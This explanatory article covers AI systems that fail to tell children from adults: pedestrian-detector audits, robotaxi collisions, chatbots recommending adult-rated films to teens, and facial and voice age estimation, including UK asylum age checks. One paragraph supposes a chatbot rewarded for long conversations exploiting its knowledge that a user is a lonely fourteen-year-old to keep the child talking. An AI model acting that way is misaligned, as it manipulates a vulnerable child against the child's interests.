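# AI systems that fail to tell children from adults or to read human behaviour

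## What does it mean for an AI system to lack social understanding?

Social understanding is the ability to tell who is nearby, what they want or are about to do, and how to act towards them. AI systems increasingly need this ability because driverless cars share the road with pedestrians, websites have to keep children away from some material, chatbots answer whoever is typing, and robots work among people of every age. These systems sometimes mistake a child for an adult or an adult for a child, or miss obvious signs in a person's behaviour. "Child" usually means a person under 18, although some laws and studies draw the line elsewhere, often at 13.

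Suppose an attentive driver is approaching a primary school at drop-off time. Several cars are double-parked, and a crossing guard is waiting at the corner. A man is holding a small boy's hand on one pavement, and a girl of about eight is on the other, looking across the road at a friend who is waving. The driver infers that there are probably more children than she can see, because the parked cars are tall enough to hide them. She also expects that the boy will stay put as long as the man holds his hand, but that the girl may run to her friend without looking, and parents who are late for work may open a car door into the traffic, so she slows down before any of this happens.

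People rely on social cues, the observable signs (gaze, posture, gesture, tone, timing) from which they infer what someone wants, feels or will do. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* distinguishes cues from signals, which are the meanings behind them, such as the confusion that a furrowed brow conveys.

### Four steps, and a failure at each

To do what this driver does, a machine would need to complete four steps: detect that someone is there, classify the person (in this case as a child or an adult), interpret their behaviour, and respond.

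If the software fails to detect a person behind the parked car, the later steps have nothing to work on. Researchers report this as a miss rate, the share of people present whom a detector fails to find. A car might detect the girl but fail at classification, labelling her a "pedestrian" and forecasting her path as it would an adult's. Or it might correctly label her a child and measure that she is standing still, but fail at interpretation, predicting that she will stay still because its forecast ignores her gaze and the friend's wave. Even when detection succeeds, the later steps can be in doubt. After a driverless Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company said the car had detected the child at once, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), while the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation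 into whether the car had shown appropriate caution so near a school.

Chatbots can respond unsuitably to teenagers even when they don't have to work out the user's age. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six language models that the user was a teenager. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to 43 requests about topics such as e-cigarettes and sex, but it gave unsuitable answers to 80% of 75 requests for films and series, often recommending titles with adult ratings. All six models did worse on the innocent-sounding requests, though for Gemini-3-Flash the difference could be due to chance. The standard for suitability is debatable, since a language model graded the answers and "teen" covers both 13-year-olds and 19-year-olds, but borderline cases alone do not explain a gap of 80 percentage points.

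### Why it matters whether the person is a child

The right response to a person depends on their age. Children are shorter than adults, so a parked car hides them for longer, and they start and turn more suddenly. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* reviews research suggesting that children between 5 and 12 choose a gap in traffic more by a car's distance than by its speed. A car 40 metres away arrives in nearly five seconds at 30 km/h and in about two and a half at 60 km/h, but a child who goes by distance alone treats both cars the same. In one experiment from the same review, children's choice of gap and the timing of their first step reached adult level by age 14.

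*Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations* puts the change in attention earlier, at about 11, in a simpler task with traffic from one direction. Younger children looked around more widely, often at things unrelated to crossing, and accepted shorter gaps in traffic. *An Evaluation of Parent and Child Perceptions About Pediatric Pedestrian Safety Skills* discusses a study in which children aged 7 to 9 crossed quickly and mentioned approaching cars, but no other hazards, as their criterion. Children are not reckless in general. In the virtual-reality experiment in *Mind the Gap*, children who had to judge whether they could step over a gap 15 metres up became more cautious, as did teenagers and adults, perhaps because children have had more practice with falling than with traffic.

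Children's speech also indicates their age. *Beyond Length* (2026) reports that the language models Mixtral-8x7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were off by an average of 1.3 and 1.03 years, respectively (mean absolute error), when estimating children's ages from transcripts. Both models may have been trained on similar transcripts, so these figures could overstate their accuracy.

The law also treats adults and children differently, so a shop may sell an adult things that it may not sell a child. A child's stated wish is a weaker reason to do what the child asks. If an adult asks how to get a ball down from the roof, the request is reason enough to explain how to use a ladder, but a helpful reply to a six-year-old tells the child to find a grown-up. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 requests of this kind for *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, on topics including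 kitchen knives, sleeping pills, bonfires and weedkiller, and worded them to give no clue to the speaker's age.

### From a score to a decision

Software that sorts people into children and adults is a classifier. It produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for how strongly a face, a voice or a piece of writing resembles those of the children in its training data. Someone then picks a threshold, and the software treats everyone who scores above it as a child.

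The scores of children and adults overlap, because a tall fifteen-year-old and a slight twenty-year-old can look much the same. Any threshold will therefore misclassify some people. Suppose 1,000 people visit a website and 200 of them are children.

| Threshold | Children flagged | Children taken for adults | Adults taken for children | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% | 80% |
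| 0.3 | 190 | 10 | 240 | 44% | 95% |

Precision is the share of flagged visitors who really are children. Recall is the share of children whom the system flagged. Lowering the threshold stops 30 children from passing as adults, but it also makes the site treat 160 more adults as children. Reducing both errors together requires a score that separates the groups more cleanly, so the choice of threshold depends on which mistake does more harm.

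Precision also depends on the proportion of visitors who are children. If only 20 of the 1,000 visitors were children, the same classifier at the 0.5 threshold would flag 16 of them along with 98 adults, and precision would drop to 14%. Published error rates also need careful reading because a "false positive" is an adult taken for a child in a system that looks for children, but a child taken for an adult in one that looks for adults.

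### What the models take in

A language model, the program inside a chatbot, receives a sequence of word fragments and computes a likely continuation. It can't see the person typing, so any information about the user's age must be in that sequence, whether in the message, in earlier conversation, or in a line the operator adds that the user doesn't see. In tests reported in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), telling models that the user was aged 7 to 11 improved their answers nearly twice as much as wording that only implied the user was a child.

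A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes the usual three parts: an image encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connector that converts these into a form the language model can accept, and the language model itself, which processes them alongside the words. Much of the information in a recording can be lost before it reaches the language model. In *PsycheMME*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on recordings of social situations. They gave models that could not accept video one still per second, up to 64 stills, and gave models that could not accept sound a transcript. Stills taken a second apart can miss a glance that lasts a third of a second, and a transcript leaves out tone of voice.

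### How psychologists divide the process

Psychologists had broken social behaviour into steps decades earlier to explain why some children are aggressive. The best-known version is the social information processing model that Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge published in 1994. In this model, a child encodes social cues, interprets them, sets a goal, thinks of possible responses, evaluates them and carries one out, drawing throughout on a store of social knowledge (summarised in Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro, 2022, *A Dual-Mode Social-Information-Processing Model to Explain Individual Differences in Children's Aggressive Behavior*).

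In one experiment recounted in *Children's Defensive Mindset* (Dodge, 2024), boys aged 7 to 12 imagined a peer doing something ambiguous, such as spilling milk on their lap, and explained why the peer had done it. Boys who blamed malice had a 60% chance of saying they would retaliate, compared with 26% for boys who thought it was an accident. In a later study with video clips, aggressive children were better than their peers at recognising real hostility but worse at recognising good intentions.

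Detection, classification, interpretation and response are a simpler version of this sequence, in which response covers every step from goal to action. Classification is an added step that the theory has little need for, because a schoolboy does not have to work out that his classmate is a child. Verhoef and colleagues also describe a fast automatic mode, in which a child goes straight from encoding the cue to a habitual reaction. Emergency braking in a car is rather like this, since it works without interpreting why someone is in the road.

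People who design AI tests have used the theory because it separates understanding from acting. *SI-Bench* (2025) uses it to grade a language model's understanding of a conversation separately from its reply. Hu and colleagues apply it to video. All 17 models they tested scored lowest on judging whether and when to step in.

### Not perceiving, not using, not caring

If the car passes the school without slowing, a bystander can't tell why. The system may not have detected the girl's glance at her friend, or it may have detected the glance without changing its forecast. It may also have correctly predicted that she might run, but its designers may have given more weight to arriving on time.

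Failure to perceive is the easiest of these to establish, because an investigator can check what input the system received. For example, a system given only a transcript cannot recover the speaker's tone of voice, however much it is trained.

It is harder to show that a system registers a cue but does not use it. Yang and colleagues examined two audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, using probes, which are small classifiers that try to detect a fact from a model's internal numbers. Both models process speech in 28 layers. In the first seven, a probe could tell a child's voice from an adult's with high accuracy, but in later layers its accuracy fell, eventually to near chance. The models' internal processing of a request diverged from their processing of the same request from a thirty-year-old when the speaker said "I'm six years old", but converged with it when only the voice revealed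 the speaker's age. The researchers attribute this to training that focuses on the words and teaches a model to disregard who is speaking.

Vision-language models can also encode a detail of an image correctly and still give an answer that ignores it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B 197 pairs of images, such as an ordinary ostrich and a doctored one with three legs, and asked for a count. The model was right on 138 of the ordinary images and 6 of the doctored ones. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number instead of the true one, a probe could read the true number from its intermediate layers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found similar behaviour in six models, whose image encoders registered alterations that hardly ever changed the answer. An ostrich's legs are not a social cue, so these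 results show that the fault exists in such models but not how often it affects their reading of people.

An AI system can also identify someone's state of mind but fail to use it to predict their behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on short stories. The model identified a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted what the character would do next only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%. On another set of stories, the gap between recognising and predicting fell below 10 percentage points or vanished in the three models tested, so it is not a fixed property of language models.

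Probe results need careful interpretation. Earlier researchers had used probes to predict users' age, gender and education from the internal state of Llama-2-Chat-13B with 94 to 98% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the model forms a representation of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that simple counts of words and letter sequences, without a language model, predicted these traits about as well. A probe that separates synthetic child voices from adult ones may likewise be detecting little more than pitch.

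The film recommendations seem to be another case of models not using information they have. When Misra and colleagues added the word "explicit" or "naughty" to the same requests, unsuitable answers fell by up to 57 points in five of the six models, mostly because the models began to refuse. In the sixth, Gemini-3-Flash, unsuitable answers rose by almost 60 points. The user's age had not changed, so the five models apparently reacted to an alarming word when the age should have been enough, although the researchers concede that the word also changes what the user is asking for.

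An indifferent system may understand a person fully and predict how its actions will affect them, yet give those effects little weight. Dodge draws this distinction for children, who may foresee that an act will make others dislike them and not care much. A chatbot might correctly work out that a user is fourteen and lonely, but if its developers had rewarded it for long conversations, it would use that knowledge to keep the child talking, and better sensors would not help.

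One way to tell indifference from a failure to use a cue is to state the cue explicitly. If the system then behaves differently, it already had the cue but was not using it. A system looks indifferent if it correctly predicts the harm when asked and goes ahead anyway. Even this is not conclusive for language models, because Llama's scores of 99.4% and 28.9% show that a model can answer one question correctly and fail to apply that answer to the next.

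## Do driverless cars detect children as reliably as adults?

In published tests on street photographs, pedestrian detectors miss children far more often than adults. The gap may well be smaller on the road, because those tests used research software on single images, while a driverless taxi combines several sensors and records each person many times as it approaches. Much less information is public about the gap on the road, and some of it comes from internal documents of one company, Cruise, that reporters obtained.

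### How a detector finds a person

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes. Each box has a confidence score for how likely it is to contain a person, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A high threshold makes the detector miss real people, and a low one may make the car brake when no one is there.

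A detector's miss rate depends heavily on its threshold setting. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in pictures taken from cars in European cities. One of them, the small general-purpose model YOLOv12-S, missed 6% of the pedestrians with no threshold, 31% with a threshold of 0.5 and 62% with a threshold of 0.75. It is therefore risky to compare miss rates from studies that used different thresholds.

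To measure a detector's miss rate, annotators draw a box by hand around each person in the test images, and a program checks whether the detector produced a matching box. Two boxes usually match if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover together. A labelled person without a match is a miss. To calculate the rate for children, the annotators also mark each person as a child or an adult, and the researchers divide the number of missed children by the total number of children. The detector only has to report "person", so it doesn't need to distinguish children from adults.

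This matching rule can be harder to meet for small boxes. Suppose an adult's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the right size 10 pixels too far to the left. The overlap is 60%, which counts as a match. If a child's box is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, the same error leaves an overlap of 33%, which counts as a miss. Errors tend to be smaller on smaller boxes, so the example exaggerates the effect, but some of the children counted as missed may have been detected, but with a badly placed box.

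### Two audits by age

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled 589 people in a standard set of street photographs as adults or children (here meaning people before puberty) and compared the published results of 33 detection methods on the two groups. Of these methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. The average gap across all 33 was about 4 percentage points. Among the best 24 it was 7 points, and their miss rate for children was 1.4 times that for adults. The audit was small, with only about 40 children, and one person did all the labelling. The photographs were not taken from cars, and only two of the methods were deep neural networks, which have since become standard.

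*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) tested eight deep networks on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Four were general detectors, which also find cars and traffic lights, and four specialised in pedestrians. Two annotators judged from appearance whether each clearly visible pedestrian was a child or an adult, and a third person settled disagreements. There was no age cutoff, so tall teenagers probably count as adults. This produced 20,115 age labels, of which 591 were for children.

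| Detector | Type | Miss rate, adults | Miss rate, children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | general | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | general | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| Faster RCNN | general | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| Cascade RCNN | general | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | pedestrian | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | pedestrian | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| MGAN | pedestrian | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
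| PRNet | pedestrian | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average | | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

Li and colleagues found that detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20.14 percentage points (written as "20.14%" in the paper). They tested eight detectors on four datasets, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. With 591 children, chance would shift one detector's miss rate by about four points in either direction, much less than any of the overall gaps.

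The detectors rank quite differently by the ratio of child to adult miss rates than by the child miss rate alone. CSP came closest to missing both groups equally often, but it missed half of the children. Cascade RCNN missed children five times as often as adults, but it missed just over a quarter of the children, so a child at the roadside is safer with it. Brandão found the same problem in 2019. The best method missed children almost twice as often as adults but still found more children than the second-best method did.

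Gaps between other groups were small. The average miss rate was 1.19 percentage points higher for women than for men and 0.44 points higher for light-skinned than for dark-skinned people, and neither difference was statistically significant. However, three of the general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by two to four points. At night, the detectors did worse on everyone, and the gap between women and men grew to 3.4 points. The detectors missed 63% of the children and 38% of the adults at night, although the night pictures contained only about 70 labelled children.

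The evidence on rain is weaker still. The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 percentage points) as in dry weather (21.3). Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias, because the gap in wet weather was no longer statistically significant for three of the four specialised detectors. But this is probably because too few children were tested. The children's rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with about 20 children.

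### Too small, or too rare?

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. A person's height in an image depends on their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a 1.2-metre child 20 metres away looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. If size were the only cause, a detector would miss the child and the adult equally often at those distances.

Neither audit made that comparison. Li and colleagues show that the children's boxes and the boxes the detectors missed were all at most 400 pixels high and 200 wide, whereas some other boxes were larger. That is consistent with their explanation, but many distant adults also have small boxes. Both audits also excluded the smallest figures before counting, in Brandão's case partly to separate the effect of age from that of size, and the gap remained.

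The other possible explanation is that few of the examples detectors learn from are children. Only 3% of the people whom Li and colleagues labelled were children. Brandão notes that 18% of the French population was under 15 at the time, and that children spend much of the working day in school, where camera-equipped cars don't film them. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) also points to under-representation in training data as the reason self-driving vehicles neglect vulnerable pedestrians, among whom it counts children up to 16.

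Li and colleagues checked whether the gap came from the imbalance between adults and children in the test pictures. They randomly discarded adults until only a fifth were left, and the gap hardly changed. This was to be expected, because the detectors and the children were the same, and a random fifth of the adults should have about the same miss rate as all of them. The check shows that the gap is not caused by the number of adults in the test, but it does not rule out the rarity of children in the training data as a cause.

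*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence on the effect of rarity. Its 2026 revision reports how well detectors find and name 18 kinds of object in recordings from cars. The score is average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into a number from 0 to 100. The best system scored 89.2 for adults and 32.1 for children. It scored 82.3 for traffic cones, which are smaller than most children but very common in the data. It scored only 16.1 for police officers, who are rare in the data, and size cannot explain that low score because they are as big as other adults. When the researchers trained part of the system on additional pictures, the average for the six rarest kinds, including children, rose from 16.9 to 23.5. However, cones all look alike, which may also help explain their high score. The scores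 also count both overlooked people and people given the wrong label as errors.

Rarity in the training data seems to matter less when a detector only has to detect a person. Three of the specialised detectors in the 2023 audit, ALFNet, CSP and MGAN, are available in versions trained on CityPersons, a mostly German image set with very few dark-skinned people. If Li and colleagues used those versions, the detectors had been trained on very few dark-skinned pedestrians but missed them only one to three percentage points more often than light-skinned ones, a difference that was not significant. This result may not carry over to children, because they differ from adults in height and proportions, whereas skin is only a small part of what is visible of a clothed person.

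Posture is a third possibility. Brandão suggested that children might be harder to find because they run, sit and bend down. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured posture, though not age, and their results count against part of this idea. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together about 7 points more often than people with legs apart or knees bent, so a running child should be easier to find than one waiting at the kerb. They also missed people with straight arms 5 points more often than people with a bent elbow, although straight arms were three times as common in the pictures. All these gaps persisted among figures taller than 110 pixels, so posture apparently matters even when the figure is large.

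These findings suggest that children's small size explains much of why detectors miss them, and that their rarity in training data does more to explain why a system that detects a child fails to label it as one. How much each factor contributes is unknown. Measuring this would require training two versions of the same detector, one on data with few children and one on data with many, and comparing their miss rates for children and adults of equal height in pixels.

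### More sensors and more images

The research detectors have some relevance to real driving, since Baidu's driving software, Apollo, uses detectors from the same YOLO family as YOLOX. But a robotaxi typically also has radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar does not need daylight, and its distance measurements can help distinguish a small figure nearby from a large one far away.

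Detectors that use only lidar are good at finding people but very poor at telling which of them are children. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) retrained lidar detectors to label children separately and got an average precision of 0.1 out of 100 for children. The standard test on the same recordings doesn't show this, because it puts children, adults, police officers and construction workers into one class, "pedestrian", which is mostly adults. According to Ma and colleagues, one of these detectors, CenterPoint, finds 95.5% of pedestrians if detections count even when the label is wrong. That figure isn't broken down by age, and children are less than a tenth of the labelled pedestrians, so CenterPoint could be missing children much more often than the figure suggests.

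Adding a camera raises the score a great deal, to 32.1 for the best system, but mostly at close range. For children more than 30 metres away the score was 1.5, compared with 63.9 for adults at that distance. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in a little over two seconds. Ma and colleagues argue that it is better to detect a child and call it an adult than not to detect it at all. They are plainly right, because a car will try to avoid a pedestrian of any age. But a car that mistakes a child for an adult will also forecast the child's behaviour as if it were an adult's, as with the girl outside the school.

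A car also has several images in which to detect a child, but this helps less than it would if each image were an independent trial. A detector that missed 26% of children in any one image, as Faster RCNN did, would then miss the same child in five successive images about once in 840 cases. But whatever caused the first miss, such as dim light or a parked van, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a joint of the arm or shoulder and 5 for a feature of the head. A parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide all of a small child except the head. Occlusion also affects lidar detectors. CenterPoint's recall across all kinds of object fell from 96% when they were almost fully visible to 84% when they were less than 40% visible.

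None of these experiments tested a complete commercial vehicle. They give good reason to expect that such a vehicle would also detect children less reliably than adults, but a miss rate of 44% on single photographs is very weak evidence of how often a robotaxi fails to detect a child in time to stop.

### The Cruise documents

In November 2023 The Intercept, an American news site, reported on internal safety documents from Cruise, the driverless-taxi division of General Motors. Gizmodo's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled to Detect Children* (2023) reports that the company knew its cars had difficulty detecting children and would not drive more cautiously near them, but kept the cars on the road. According to the documents, the cars had also had little exposure to children. This rarity affects the safety record as well as the training data. A company whose cars have encountered few children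 cannot estimate from experience how often they would hit one, so a record without such collisions is weak evidence that the cars are safe around children.

The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reports that on one test drive the software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 miles per hour (45 km/h). An audit like Li and colleagues' would have counted this dummy as detected. The fault lay somewhere after detection, as it may have in Santa Monica, where Waymo says its car detected the child immediately.

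Cruise replied that its cars had lost track of children in simulation and that it had fixed the fault. Losing track of a child is in one respect worse than missing one in a single photograph, because tracking should keep following a person through images in which the detector misses them. Without miss rates for children and adults before and after the fix, outsiders cannot tell how large the fault was or whether the fix worked.

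## How well can AI judge a person's age from a face or a voice?

The best face software is now off by about a year and a half, on average, for teenagers. That is accurate enough to tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but often not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. General-purpose language models are less reliable with voices. In a 2026 test on children under 13, they placed the speaker over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of answers, depending on the model and the recording. Websites that have to keep children out and officials deciding where a teenager will sleep depend on a correct age judgement, whereas a driverless car will still try to avoid a child it mistakes for an adult.

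### How software estimates age from a face

Developers train an age estimator on photographs of people whose ages they know. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science briefing service, the system captures an image of a face, converts it into numbers, and uses the patterns it learned in training to estimate an age from them. Age estimation does not identify anyone, unlike facial recognition, which compares a face with other pictures. In Biometric Update's trade news report *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*, Chris Allgrove of the testing company Ingenium Biometrics says that these systems assess skin texture, face shape and proportions. Training takes hundreds of thousands of images, and privacy concerns make children's photographs hard to collect.

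The US standards institute, NIST, runs the main public test. Developers submit their software, and NIST applies it to about 11 million official photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. The newest results, from 6 November 2026, cover up to 61 programs. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* reports that the best program for teenagers aged 13 to 17, from Innovatrics, was off by an average of 1.45 years on Mexican visa photographs. The best for children of 12 and under was off by 0.91 years, and the best for adults under 65 by 2.6 years.

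A newer version of a program can be worse for children. According to Biometric Update, the latest submission from the developer Shufti is off by 11.9 years for children, up from 2.9, although its error for people 65 and over fell from 10.3 years to 5.9.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A program can easily misjudge whether someone is over a legal age limit if their true age is within a year or two of it. If a program's average error were 1.45 years and its errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, it would estimate that about 39% of people aged seventeen and a half were 18 or over, as well as 20% of those aged sixteen and a half and 8% of those aged fifteen and a half.

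Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, an analysis of NIST's results from August 2026, found that most programs tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. Mean absolute error does not show this bias, because estimating a 17-year-old as 14 counts the same as estimating them as 20, although only the second mistake lets a child into an adult service.

The software also consistently overestimates some people's ages. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's report on the test, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran the programs on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took over two decades. The first six programs nearly always overestimated his age, typically by about five years, and the researchers could not explain why. The estimates also changed by one to three years, on average, between photographs taken a day apart. Averaging the estimates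 from several pictures would reduce this daily variation but not the five-year overestimate.

### Clearing only those who look well over the limit

Shops and websites leave a buffer for these errors. If the legal age is 18, they might set a "challenge age" of 25, clear anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older, and ask everyone else for proof of age. The table shows the share of people cleared by the company Regula's program, one of the more accurate in the August 2025 edition of NIST's report, when given good-quality photographs.

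| True age | Cleared with a challenge age of 25 | Cleared with a challenge age of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 19 | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 3.1% |

The buffer greatly reduces the number of children taken for adults, though less than the average error would suggest. On the same kind of photograph, this program's mean absolute error was 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24. If its errors followed a bell curve, it would estimate about one 17-year-old in 300 to be 25 or older, but the actual figure was about one in 40. The difference probably comes partly from the general tendency to overestimate teenagers' ages and partly from the program's poor accuracy for some groups of people.

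The extra checks fall mainly on young adults. With a challenge age of 25, 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds would have to prove their age. Across all ages from 18 to 71, counted equally, the share is 12.6%, and it rises to 19.0% with a challenge age of 28. Even a perfect estimator would send about 13% of these adults for a further check with a challenge age of 25, because seven of the 54 ages are below it. Better software would therefore spare very few adults a check unless the shop also lowered the challenge age.

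Airport photographs are a harder test, because the lighting and the angle of the head vary. In the November 2026 results, Intellicheck's program did best on these pictures, putting 0.2% of underage males and 0.3% of underage females at 25 or over. Shufti's rates were 2.9% and 13.8%. Biometric Update found that only one of the 61 programs, from Idemia, kept this error below 1% for both sexes, on every type of photograph, and at both the UK and US drinking ages. But these rates pool several ages, so they will be lower in a test with many 14-year-olds than in one where most of the children are 17.

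### Differences by sex and region of birth

Most programs mistake girls for adults more often than they do boys. In the August 2025 edition of NIST's evaluation, 30 of the 33 programs estimated that a larger share of girls than boys aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over, although NIST did not match the two groups by exact age. NIST tested only how well the programs work, so it does not explain the difference.

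NIST has no figures by skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues consider it technically unsound to infer skin tone from photographs, and note that face software may respond to many other features, such as jaws, eyebrows and cheekbones. They use region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity instead. Results can differ widely between regions. With a challenge age of 25, a program from the German company Cognitec cleared 8% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa (give or take three percentage points) and 0.6% of those born in Eastern Europe. For 17-year-old boys, the figures were 4% for West Africa, 0.6% for East Africa and zero for Eastern Europe.

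East African girls do not fare worst with every program. One from Dermalog cleared 31% of East European girls and 11% of East African girls. A buyer therefore needs to check the results for the people who will use the service rather than rely on a general ranking. In the November 2026 round, Innovatrics's program had the smallest gap between the groups it judged oldest and youngest for their age, and that gap still averaged 2.0 years.

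### Asylum seekers who say they are children

In a shop, these errors lead to an illegal sale or an annoyed customer. The UK Home Office, the country's interior ministry, plans to use the same technology on asylum seekers who arrive without documents and say they are under 18.

Immigration officers currently decide such cases from appearance, demeanour and any other information available. The Home Office guide *Facial age estimation*, published in May 2026, says officers should treat a person as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that the person's looks and behaviour very strongly suggest someone "significantly over 18". If doubt remains, the person goes to a local authority as a child, and social workers often assess the person more fully.

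A child mistaken for an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and may face detention. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) adds that the child loses safeguards in the asylum claim, such as having a responsible adult at the interview, and can challenge the first decision only through judicial review, a court procedure. An adult mistaken for a child may end up living or going to school with children, which could put those children at risk.

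Officers already make many mistakes. According to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*, they judged 1,885 people to be adults between July and December 2025, and later assessments found that 326 (17%) were children. Another 377 cases were still pending, so the final figure may be higher. Jha cites an official inspection of 100 earlier decisions. Local authorities had reviewed 29 people in that sample whom the Home Office treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. That rate is much higher, but the cases that reach a second assessment are probably more doubtful.

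The Home Office says that face software would let officers test their judgement against an estimate with known limits, and that officers would still make every decision. Ministers also want to catch adults who pose as children. In LBC's *AI face-scanning tool to check age of asylum seekers*, the border security minister, Alex Norris, says that adults making false claims have diverted support from children at risk. The department awarded a £322,000 contract in May 2026, with Cognitec as the subcontractor. It was testing the technology during 2026 and had not put it into use by November. *UK to use AI to flag adult migrants allegedly posing as children* (Solmaz, 2026) reports that a trial on live cases at a processing centre in Dover should come before a wider rollout in mid-2027. The National Physical Laboratory is to review the tests independently. In October, the campaign group Foxglove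 complained in *Email Shabana Mahmood* that the Home Office was refusing to publish its impact assessments.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked Home Office report from April 2025. The department had tested seven programs on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. On average, the best supplier's program estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. It is unclear whether that supplier was Cognitec. The program's average error was twice as large for men from Sub-Saharan Africa as for other groups, and it reached 4.6 years for Sub-Saharan girls under 18. People from this region were also the largest group whose age officials questioned in 2025. About 500 people in the test had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when the software would be used. Those photographs were routinely worse than later ones. The department could not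 tell whether poor estimates came from the photographs or from the effects of a hard journey on people's faces.

Lighthouse Reports separately analysed NIST's results for the program that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The program judged more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds to be over 18 from border photographs, and more than a third from better-quality photographs. (Jha attributes the first figure to the leaked report, but it comes from the NIST data.) It classed over half of 16-year-olds born in West Africa as adults, compared with under a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe. Cognitec replied that such differences affect every program NIST tests, that they often come from image quality, and that its own differences are small compared with those of similarly accurate software.

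The officers' 17% is the share of their "adult" decisions that turned out to be mistaken, while the software's two-thirds is the share of 16-year-olds it would put over 18. These figures can't be compared fairly, because that would require the officers and the software to assess the same people.

A high challenge age would make mistaking children for adults much rarer. In NIST's 2025 results, an earlier Cognitec program judged only 2.7% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over from good photographs. But it judged only 12.5% of 20-year-olds to be 25 or over, so most young adults who claimed to be 17 would still be in doubt, and they are presumably many of the people ministers want to catch. The Home Office guide says the software can allow a margin of error similar to the one officers use, but doesn't give its size. Lighthouse Reports also found that the relative gap between groups grows as the challenge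 age rises. West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as East Europeans to be taken for adults with a challenge age of 18, and more than ten times as likely with one of 24, although fewer children were affected overall.

The software will give officers a useful second opinion, as the plan assumes, only if it tends to be right where they are wrong. Officers would use it on young people who already look too old to them, and a face that misleads an officer may well mislead a program trained on faces. Kalina's portraits show that different programs can share such an error. Officers may also defer to a number on a screen, as Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch warns in Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*. A test would help settle this if it compared officers' decisions with and without the software for people whose ages officials later established from documents.

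### Children's voices

Young children tend to talk to AI systems instead of typing, so a product may have only their voice to judge their age by. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from two collections of American children's speech to test language models that accept sound directly. Kids Voice Assistant has recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10. My Science Tutor has classroom recordings of pupils aged roughly 8 to 11, of whom the researchers chose 250 at random.

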